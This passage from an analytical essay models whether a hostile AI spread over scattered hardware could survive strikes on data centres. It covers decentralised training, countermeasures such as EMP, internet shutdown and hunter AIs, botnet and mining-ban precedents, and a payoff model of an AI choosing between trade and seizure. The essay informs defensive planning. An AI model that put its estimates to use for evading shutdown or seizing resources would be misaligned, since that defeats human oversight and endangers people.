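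To train anything larger on such cards, a network has to divide the model's layers among them, as for inference, and the cards also have to pass gradients back along the chain. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between cards but quadruples the computation each card does, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. But a larger model may need more cards in each chain, and the block of layers with the least computing power limits the speed of the whole network.

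The best evidence that scattered machines can train a model together comes from Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained between May and June 2026. It has 8.6 billion parameters, divided into seven blocks. Uncompressed, the results passed from one block to the next would have been 671 megabits for each 4,096-token text, which takes more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second link. The team designed the model to need only a hundredth of that data. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, with no more than about 60 at a time, and machines joined or left almost 1,300 times. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a cluster of H100s would have.

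This is a real achievement with unreliable machines, but they weren't typical home computers. Participants needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection, and half of them had more than 500 GB of ordinary memory. Pluralis ran the first and last blocks entirely on its own machines. All the chips together equaled only about 40 H100s. The final loss was close to that of a run on a dedicated cluster, but that run used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the compression itself raised the loss.

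### Reinforcement learning

The methods so far are for pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

This second stage is easier to spread across scattered machines because much of the work is inference. The machines that generate attempts don't need to exchange anything with each other. They download new weights now and then and send back text. Only the machines that change the weights need fast links. Epoch AI explains that the attempts can come from a version of the model two to five updates old, which lets the downloads happen in the background.

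In 2025 Prime Intellect used this approach on more than 800 machines to make INTELLECT-2, an improved version of an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating attempts took four times as much compute as training on them, so about four-fifths of the computation could run on scattered hardware. Each machine generating attempts still had to hold the model, and a frontier model wouldn't fit on a gaming card. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on centralised hardware.

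Reinforcement learning may be the most realistic route for a hostile AI with dispersed hardware, because it could start from its own weights or from an open-weight model and skip pretraining. Nobody has shown how much reinforcement learning can improve a model without a better base. Erdil cautioned in Transformer that researchers understand this kind of training less well than pretraining.

### What scattered machines have trained so far

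A common rule for estimating the compute of a pretraining run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, this gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The table compares this training run with three others done over the internet. Consilience is a model from the company Nous Research.

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Compute |
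|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Approved participants | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants with at least 8 B200s each | about 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus Pluralis's own | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |

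Decoupled DiLoCo is a different kind of case because it ran on Google's own data-centre chips. Douillard reports that a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The technical paper tests the method on smaller models, including a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. In the benchmark comparison Douillard gives, models trained this way averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training.

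Covenant-72B shows that a scattered run can produce a respectable model. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 70B on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't controlled, and Covenant-72B benefited from nearly three years of progress in training data and methods. Two earlier runs did much worse on MMLU, with INTELLECT-1 scoring 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%, which is no better than guessing between four answers.

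The hardware behind Covenant-72B was also not very scattered. A B200 is a data-centre chip a little over twice as fast as an H100, so 20 participants with eight B200s each had roughly 360 H100-equivalents in 20 places. A strike on large data centres might miss some of these servers, but switching them all off would mean reaching far fewer places than if the same computing power came from gaming cards.

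In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B hasn't narrowed this gap much, since Epoch's estimates imply that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 1,000 times Covenant-72B's compute. The gap with typical frontier models is smaller. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is at most about 200 times Covenant-72B's compute. Anthropic's most capable models may have taken more. A commenter on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a forum post about the disclosure, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be about 600 times Covenant-72B's compute.

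Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs was growing fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The runs in the table show no sign that the 20-fold pace continued in 2026. Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used a tenth as much.

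### How much hardware a network could gather

Epoch AI thinks the technical problems can largely be solved, but doubts that a decentralised network could collect enough chips. It judges what is possible from two earlier networks.

Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing network, uses people's computers to simulate proteins. At its peak in 2020, it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, the speed of about 2,400 H100s. If every machine trained at full speed for 100 days, the network would perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. However, the chips in the Pluralis-8B run trained at about 24% of their rated speed. At that rate, a network like Folding@home would perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times what was used to train Covenant-72B.

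Bitcoin gives a much higher bound. The machines that process its transactions, with their buildings and power supply, are worth about $30 billion. Their chips do only one kind of calculation, so they can't train AI models, but they indicate how much hardware people will buy and run for a network with no central owner if the network pays them. Epoch AI estimates that the same money would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. It concludes from the two cases that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

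Epoch AI estimates that the network that trained Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. That estimate is probably ten times too high. An average of 17 participants each processed about 12 million tokens per 20-minute round, which works out to about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that speed, the network was about 35 times slower than Folding@home, which is consistent with Epoch's lower bound of 30, and about 4,000 times slower than the frontier data centre.

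Neither network closely resembles one that a hostile AI would run. Folding@home's volunteers approved of its purpose, and Bitcoin's operators bought their machines over many years to earn money. A hostile AI with money could also pay participants, but large payments might attract attention. Interest in decentralised training is also small at present. Only 612 clients, counted by internet address, asked to join the Pluralis-8B run over its whole length. Both bounds also apply to a world with intact data centres, where participants can rent powerful chips. After a strike on those centres, participants would depend more on gaming cards.

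Epoch AI concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is feasible in principle, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. That judgement is sound for companies and volunteers trying to keep up with a growing frontier. But a hostile AI in a world that had destroyed its data centres would need only enough compute to train a model better than those it already had.

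### Falling compute requirements

The compute needed for a model of a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms and training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that the compute needed to reach the same ability falls about sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four other estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year. The lower figure is a less direct measure of training because it rests mainly on the cost of running models, but it is reasonable as a cautious estimate.

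Anthropic's disclosure supports the view that algorithms have driven much of the recent progress. In a statement published by Willison (2025), the company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7, its leading model early that year, was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. The 2026 models were far more capable, yet most were still below 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN, that threshold includes reinforcement learning, so the extra ability didn't come from a large training stage left out of the count.

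Suppose a hostile AI held on to 10,000 H100-equivalents of scattered hardware, METR's threshold for large-scale replication and about four times Folding@home at its peak. At 24% of rated speed, these machines would perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Dividing by six for the losses Epoch AI expects with 10,000 copies of a model leaves the equivalent of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a data centre. If the hardware stays the same while algorithms improve by a factor g each year, then after t years the AI could train a model that would take

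3.5 × 10^24 × g^t FLOP

with today's algorithms.

| Time after the strike | Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| One year | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Two years | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Three years | 7.6 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^25 |

At the faster rate, the AI could match a run of 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, in just under two years. At the slower rate, it would need more than three and a half. With a tenth of the hardware, every compute figure falls by at least a factor of six, even after allowing for the smaller losses in a smaller network. That would add about a year at the faster rate and two at the slower one. The calculation favors the AI by assuming that 10,000 H100-equivalents would work together on one model, since the Pluralis-8B network had only about 40.

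The faster rate probably wouldn't last after a strike. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. At the end of 2025 OpenAI alone was using roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training, nearly 90 times the stock in this example. If the AI used all its machines for one training run, it would have none left for experiments.

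Past progress also depended on research expanding rapidly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that research staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year while efficiency improved 2.5-fold. If discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out, a research effort that stopped growing would yield smaller and smaller percentage gains.

Some improvements also help more at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a study comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. To match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, the older design would have needed six times the compute. At 10^17 FLOP it would have needed 28 times as much, and the study extrapolates to 91 times at the scale of the first transformer in 2017. Much of the measured gain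 in efficiency therefore came from using more compute. A hostile AI with a fixed stock of computing power would miss the part of each year's progress that depends on larger runs, so a yearly rate of progress measured while compute was growing overstates what it could achieve.

There are also reasons to expect faster progress. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said AI capabilities may improve more quickly as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. A hostile AI good at such research might need fewer experiments for each discovery. It could also use any research that humans kept publishing after the strike, which would take none of its own compute to produce.

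## Comparing other means of reaching dispersed machines

A strike on the big data centres would leave scattered machines that could keep a hostile AI running and perhaps improving. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what could still stop an AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer considers only methods that the United States could use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. After a brief look, Vermeer excludes strikes on power stations and computing sites because they would be hard to scale up worldwide. The site counts above support that judgement, even without counting home computers.

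The remaining options were electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI sent against the hostile one. The paper assumes a threat so grave that people would accept severe harm to themselves to end it.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space sends a fast, intense electromagnetic pulse to the ground. The pulse creates a voltage in any metal it passes through, roughly

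voltage = field strength × length of the conductor

At the benchmark peak of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre wire picks up 500 volts, which could destroy small electronic parts. Longer wires pick up more, so a computer attached to power and network cables is more exposed than one with nothing plugged in. A slower part of the same pulse can damage power grids.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal walls cut the field to a tenth, which would leave 50 volts in the same wire, and concrete and masonry also help. Many devices also have some protection against static shocks. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off, and suspects that large computing facilities are among the better-shielded buildings. Computers in ordinary houses are probably easier to damage. But an unplugged disk in a drawer has almost no wire to pick up the pulse,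 so copies of the weights could easily survive even if the machines around them didn't.

Covering large areas would also take many explosions, because each produces a strong field, more than three-quarters of the peak, over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. That tenth could include most of the world's cities, and therefore most of its gaming cards, but also most of its people. Exploding the weapons higher up would reach a wider area, but with a weaker field. The explosions would have to be spread out in time, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which has to settle before the next can work properly.

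Vermeer sets four conditions for using nuclear weapons to disable an AI's hardware with an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse has to damage the equipment, there have to be enough weapons and vehicles to deliver them, the attack has to hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight back, and other nuclear powers must not retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. The third is particularly doubtful when the AI is dispersed. People would lose electricity, telephones and computers over whole regions, and an AI restored from a backup would then face opponents who could barely communicate. The fourth is also hard to meet, since nuclear weapons exploding over other countries would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer would rather cut the power to the AI's machines when people know which ones to target.

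### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would leave the hostile AI's machines running but separate them from one another. New copies could not spread online, and existing copies could not coordinate. A shutdown would also stop most decentralised training and any model split between several homes. A model small enough to fit on one gaming card would keep running, but it could only affect things it could reach without the internet.

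The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which exchange information about the addresses each can reach. A few very large companies carry traffic between the others. If all of these companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But no official list of these companies exists, most are probably based outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might restore the routes. Vermeer also thinks a very capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks.

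Shutting down the naming system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, could stop most people from using the internet while hardly slowing the AI. Names exist for people's convenience, and software can use the numbers directly. The system looks easier to shut down because 12 organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of it and their nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. A less serious problem is that shutting down every root server would take about a day to have its full effect, since other computers keep local copies of the records.

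Physical disconnection would be more robust, but there is too much to disconnect. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Traffic is concentrated, so disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. Private links, satellites and connections within countries would carry some of the rest. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful.

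A partial shutdown might still delay the training of a successor, because training needs far more bandwidth than the short texts agents can use to coordinate. If people destroyed only the fast routes, the existing AI could still communicate over the slow ones.

Shutting down the internet would do enormous harm, because payments, traffic control, public safety and much of industry depend on it. It would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and clear the machines one by one, and organise the search without the internet.

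### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that might clear a hostile AI from the computers it was using. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto those computers and use up their processing power on useless calculations. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the hostile AI and delete them. Both would have to get into other people's computers and stay there, which Vermeer assumes is feasible because the hostile AI would already have done the same.

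The main danger is losing control of the new AI as well. If people restrict a hunter enough to be sure of controlling it, it may be too weak to defeat an unrestricted opponent, but if they give it enough independence to win, they may end up with two hostile AIs. Vermeer suspects that a hunter can't be both effective and controllable. An off-switch in the digital vermin would help people remove them afterwards, but the hostile AI could find and use it first.

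A hunter could have far more compute than the hostile AI, because people could run it in data centres while the hostile AI ran on scattered devices. If the hostile AI had 10,000 H100-equivalents and people had all 35 million in the world's data centres, the ratio would be 3,500 to 1. A strike that destroyed 90% of those data centres would cut the ratio to 350 to 1, and an internet shutdown would stop the hunter from reaching other machines.

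The order of these methods would therefore matter a great deal. Vermeer suggests a layered defence that starts with specialised AI, then shuts down the internet to contain whatever is left, and uses nuclear pulses only as a last resort. This order makes sense because each step removes something that the previous one needs. But even if the specialised AI succeeded, it would reach only machines that were switched on and connected, so it would miss stored copies of the weights.

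Vermeer's paper concludes that existing methods probably wouldn't defeat an AI that had spread worldwide. It rates specialised AI as somewhat more promising than the other options, though highly speculative. It recommends that governments plan together before a crisis, and it puts most weight on preventing one. The paper considers only what one country could do quickly and globally, so its conclusions don't cover slow, local or jointly organised measures, which are the usual ways of dealing with millions of scattered objects.

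### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025, in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, they first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

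All four groups wanted to counterattack, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines selectively, but thought the government would be bad at this. The government would need help from the companies that make, sell and operate the machines, some of them abroad.

Players in two exercises disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Relying on civilians is crude, but it addresses dispersal because owners know where their machines are and governments mostly don't.

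The players also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, so that the two governments could act together against a rogue AI. But until they knew who was responsible, they had to consider that China might have launched the attack, in which case they would have wanted to mobilise against it. They saw cooperating and mobilising as incompatible. A government unsure of the culprit could lose the days in which the AI was easiest to contain.

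The exercises are better evidence of what a government would lack than of which responses would work. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the designers decided beforehand how far the AI would spread.

### Power cuts and ageing hardware

Governments could instead cut the electricity to a region. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so those two governments could cut the power to roughly four-fifths of it without cutting power in any other country.

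Gaming cards are much harder to single out. A hostile AI using 100,000 of the world's 150 million or more would have at most one in every 1,500. If its cards were spread evenly, a blackout would turn off almost entirely other people's cards, along with refrigerators, water pumps and hospital equipment. The AI's machines could start again as soon as the power came back.

Kazakhstan provides some evidence that the effect is temporary. In August 2021 the country had about 18% of the world's Bitcoin mining, the computing that processes the currency's transactions. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), repeated power cuts late that year and a week-long internet shutdown early in 2022 forced miners to stop temporarily. Yet the country's mining power in January 2022 was only 9% below its October peak, and some of that drop may have come from higher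 taxes and a crackdown on unregistered miners.

People could also stop maintaining the machines and selling parts for them, then wait for the chips to fail. If a constant share f of the chips fails each year, then

share still working after t years = (1 − f)^t

Estimates of f differ widely, even when they come from the same computer. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) studied the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran for nearly seven years until 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an average life of about 2.8 years from that study and so assumes that roughly 30% of chips are lost each year.

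That is probably too high. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses records for 19,319 Titan GPUs, including replacements, and counts 4,220 first failures of the two main kinds. About 78% of the GPUs had no such failure during observation. Some left service early, so more would have failed if they had stayed, but an average life of 2.8 years would imply far more failures.

Cooling made a large difference to how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Cold air entered the cabinets from below, and the GPUs at the top failed sooner. From the survival curves, Goedecke estimates in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95% of the GPUs in the bottom section lasted three years. After six years, more than 90% still worked in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest, which implies annual losses of under 2% and about 8%. Newer chips use more power, but the only figure available for them,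 a 9% annual failure rate that SpaceDaily attributes to a Meta study of its Llama model, is similar to the rate for Titan's warmest positions.

| Share of chips failing each year | Working after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Titan's coolest positions) | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 9% (Meta) | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 30% (*GATE*) | 34% | 17% | 3% |

AI chips can apparently stay in use for longer than the two or three years that some financial critics of the industry consider realistic. Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, and Fortune (2025) quotes analysts who say Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. Goedecke traces a popular version of the critics' claim to an anonymous Google employee quoted by an anonymous investor. A sounder argument is that chips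 become unprofitable after a few years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but a hostile AI short of hardware would have no reason to discard a chip for being inefficient.

The middle row is therefore the most reasonable guess for maintained chips. Losses would be heavier without maintenance, though nobody has measured by how much. Titan needed three rounds of rework to keep running, two of them on the mechanical assembly around the GPUs. Fans and power supplies also wear out, and old chips may fail faster than the formula's constant rate.

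Neglect would probably disrupt training before it disrupted inference. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) uses two and a half years of error records from a system with A100s and H100s, and projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to cope with GPU failures. Without spares, a large training run would lose time at every failure, while separate copies of a model would keep running.

It would be hard to withhold replacement parts from the AI without also withholding them from other buyers. If 9% of its 100,000 gaming cards failed each year, it would need 9,000 replacements, while ordinary buyers were getting about 50 million new cards a year. People would have to check who was buying each card or stop selling the cards altogether. Remote locks built into chips might disable machines much faster than ageing does, but they would work only on machines that had them.

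Better software could also make up for the lost hardware. To keep doing the same amount of work, the AI would need its programs to become 10% more efficient each year if it lost 9% of its hardware annually, or 43% more efficient if it lost 30%. Both figures are far below the slower estimate of recent algorithmic progress, 2.5-fold a year. Progress would slow after a strike, but ageing alone would make the AI weaker every year only if progress slowed dramatically.

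### Botnets and banned Bitcoin miners

Nobody has tried to clear a hostile AI from scattered computers, but police and security companies have often tried to clear botnets. These are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge.

Conficker, one of the largest botnets, appeared in November 2008. In early 2009 a group of companies, researchers and internet registries began taking over the web addresses from which infected computers fetched their instructions. This largely cut off the criminals, although two small mistakes that March let them update part of the network. Removing the infection took far longer, and *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million computers still infected after six years.

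The number of infections kept rising until about the end of 2010 because the worm could spread without instructions. It then fell by 37% a year in the median of the 62 countries that Asghari and colleagues compared. At that rate, a 90% fall takes almost five years. Several countries had set up national centres to help owners clean their computers, but infections fell no faster there. The clean-up even seemed slower than the replacement of computers that ran Windows XP, an old version of Microsoft's operating system.

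Cutting off the criminals behind Conficker made it mostly harmless, and the same approach could work against an AI whose agents depended on a model running on a few servers. If each machine held the weights, people would have to find and clean each computer, which is slow. They would probably try harder than they did with Conficker, which internet providers may have considered too harmless to bother with. But a hostile AI might reinfect cleaned computers, whereas Conficker's makers had abandoned it.

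Police were much quicker with Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other harmful programs. On 27 January 2021, Eurojust announced in *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* that authorities from eight countries had taken control of its infrastructure. About 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected since the previous April, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Police used Emotet's update system to send the computers a file that cut them off from the criminals. SecurityWeek reported that another update removed Emotet from roughly one million of them on 25 April.

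Emotet came back within seven months of the removal. In mid-November another botnet, TrickBot, began installing new versions of Emotet on computers it already controlled (The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021)). The new network was small, and The Record expected it to need many months to regain its old size. The police had broken up the original network, but Emotet's makers still had the program and a partner that could distribute it. A hostile AI whose weights survived a clean-up would be in a similar position if it still had a partner or some machines.

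Botnets are software, so removing them leaves the computers intact. China's ban on Bitcoin mining in June 2021 is a better test of what happens when a government tries to stop people from running hardware. The ban switched off about 70% of the world's mining power, which fell to 57 exahashes per second (a measure of how fast miners perform calculations) on 27 June. By 21 December it had climbed back to 194, almost the level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.

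Much of the recovery came from miners who moved abroad, but mining also continued inside China. The country's reported share was zero in July and August, then 22% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that so much mining could have restarted in a month, and thinks many miners had probably never stopped and had disguised their location. The ban was still in force at the end of October 2025, when China had 14% of the world's mining, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

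This is discouraging, because mining machines use a lot of electricity and China has a powerful state. Yet the ban had weaknesses that a campaign against a hostile AI might avoid. Mining was still legal in many other countries, so owners could move their machines there, and they were protecting an income, whereas a hostile AI would threaten the people hosting it. If the United States and China enforced a ban together, it would be much harder to move hardware out of reach, which is another reason to set up the back channel that RAND's players wanted. Covert operation within each country would still be a problem, especially if the AI paid people who didn't know what they were hosting.

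## Adding up what survives and what it does to a hostile AI's choice

None of these methods would reach every machine, so a hostile AI could expect to keep some hardware after a strike. Whether that makes it willing to risk one depends on what it could still do with that hardware and what it could have gained by trading with people.

### A worked example

The number of copies an AI could still run in the surviving data centres is

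copies = S × (1 − t × k) × u ÷ c

where S is the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, t the share of it in sites that people can target, k the fraction of that share that a strike destroys, u the share of surviving chips that the AI can use, and c the number of chips each copy needs.

The values in this example are illustrative. Suppose the stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, 80% of them are in targetable sites, and a strike destroys 90% of the chips at those sites. That destroys 14.4 million and leaves 5.6 million. If the AI can use 1% of the survivors, it has 56,000. At eight chips per copy, enough for a compressed Llama 3.1 405B, it can run 7,000 copies.

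Each copy could work on many tasks at once. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, and the compressed weights take up 405 GB, which leaves 235 GB for the tasks. If each task needs 7 GB, the figure given above for 8,000 tokens on a gaming card, one copy has room for 33 tasks and all the copies together have room for about 230,000. Tasks of 20,000 tokens would need about 16 GB each, which lowers the total to about 100,000.

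The example's figure of 20 million matches sales up to the end of 2025, though the running stock is now perhaps 35 million. Its 80% is a guess, far above the 46% in the 99 listed data centres. By the site count above, destroying 72% of the world's compute, as in the example, would require hitting about 190 sites if the unlisted ones average 100 megawatts, or about 450 if they average 25 megawatts.

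### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many copies result.

| Assumption | In the example | A value that gives fewer copies | A value that gives more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, in H100-equivalents | 20 million | 12 million: 4,200 | 35 million: 12,250 |
| Share in targetable sites | 80% | 95%: 3,600 | 46%: 14,650 |
| Share of that compute destroyed | 90% | 100%: 5,000 | 50%: 15,000 |
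| Share of survivors the AI can use | 1% | 0.1%: 700 | 10%: 70,000 |
| Chips per copy | 8 | 18: 3,100 | 1: 56,000 |

The share of surviving chips that the AI can use matters most because it is the hardest to estimate. METR's replication threshold would be about 0.2% of the surviving chips. Chip smugglers, who had an easier task, obtained about 3% of the world's stock. A figure of 1% lies between the two, but there is no evidence that it is right.

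The number of copies that can run also depends heavily on how many chips each copy needs, but a model that fits on one H100 is weaker than one that needs eight. Kimi-K3 needs at least 18, even at 4 bits per parameter. A hostile AI might gain less from running 56,000 copies of a small model than from running 7,000 copies of a large one.

A more thorough strike would achieve little. Of the 5.6 million surviving H100-equivalents, 4 million were never targets, so even a perfect strike on the targetable sites would only cut the number of copies from 7,000 to 5,000. Halving the share of surviving chips that the AI can use would instead cut it to 3,500. Once the large sites are gone, people could therefore gain more by getting the owners of the remaining chips to check who is using them than by attacking again.

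The uncertainties also multiply. Assuming eight chips per copy in both cases, the low values from all the other rows give 75 copies, and the high values give about 340,000. Consumer hardware would add to these totals. One percent of the consumer hardware estimated earlier to be available at any moment would be worth between 770 and 89,000 H100-equivalents, although much of it could run only smaller models.

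### How this compares with the aims of denial

The least demanding aim was to stop the AI from training a successor. Gathered in one place, 56,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for at least one training run on the scale of GPT-4, since Epoch AI estimates that a million could handle dozens at once. The same chips would do less if they were scattered, performing about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at the 24% of rated speed that the Pluralis-8B network reached. Losses from splitting the work among 7,000 groups of eight chips would reduce that to the equivalent of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

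If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the AI could match a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than a year. At 2.5-fold a year, it would need about 21 months. Both estimates are optimistic for the AI, because the run would be about 40 times larger than any that scattered machines have completed, and all 7,000 copies would have to stop other work while it lasted. Still, the strike in this example would delay a successor without ruling one out.

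The strike does more to limit the AI's scale. Suppose the AI had been running about 109,000 copies on 870,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI used to serve its customers at the end of 2025. It would lose 94% of those copies. The remaining 56,000 H100-equivalents would be about half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2023. That would be a severe loss for an AI trying to run factories or fight a war, but 7,000 copies of a capable model running around the clock could still do a lot of research or fraud.

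Removing every copy fails outright in this example, since thousands are still running.

### The choice between trading and seizing

Let V be what the AI gets from seizing people's resources if denial fails, T what it gets from trade, R what it keeps if denial succeeds, and d the chance that denial succeeds. V, T and R measure how well each outcome serves the AI's own goals, on any convenient scale. Seizure is worth (1 − d)V + dR on average, so the AI does better by trading when

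T > (1 − d)V + dR

As long as V is larger than R, this is the same as

d > (V − T) ÷ (V − R)

The top of the fraction is how much more the AI would get from a successful seizure than from trade. The bottom is how much the AI would lose if denial succeeded. The table gives the chance of successful denial that people must exceed when V is 100.

| What trade yields | R = 0 | R = 20 | R = 40 | R = 60 |
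|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 90 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| T = 60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No chance is high enough |
| T = 30 | 0.70 | 0.88 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

When trade is worth 60 to the AI (T = 60) and it would keep nothing after a defeated seizure (R = 0), people need a better than 40% chance of defeating the seizure to deter it. If the AI would keep 40, they need a better than 67% chance. Once R reaches T, denial can't deter the AI, because even a defeated seizure leaves it at least as well off as trade would.

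*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) makes the most detailed argument that T could be high. Its model starts with people and AIs who can either attack or leave each other alone. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than they would have had in peace. The ratio of 3,000 to 5,000 equals the ratio of T to V in the middle row of the table, but the comparison is loose because the 5,000 already allows for the costs and risks of attacking.

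Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 exchanges yield more than the 5,000 from an attack. T is then larger than V, and peace doesn't depend on denying the AI its hardware.

That result requires a patient AI. The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. A footnote suggests that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only if the discounting is mild. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000.

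A commenter on the forum essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* thinks T would be close to zero. The commenter expects such an AI to share almost no values with people, and doubts that people could commit in advance to sharing with it. The first reason is weak, because buyers and sellers can trade without sharing goals, as long as they want different things from the exchange. The doubt about commitment is more serious. If the AI saw an even chance that people would shut it down after it had cooperated, a T of 60 would fall to 30. With R at zero, people would then need a 70% chance of successful denial instead of 40%. A believable promise to leave a cooperative AI alone could therefore help as much as a large improvement in the ability to strike.

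### Why dispersal counts twice

Spreading an AI across more machines increases what it would keep after a strike, so people need a higher chance of success even as the strike becomes harder to carry out. Suppose dispersal raises R from 5 to 30 and lowers d from 0.7 to 0.5. The table shows what seizure is then worth to the AI on average, with V still at 100.

| | d = 0.7 | d = 0.5 |
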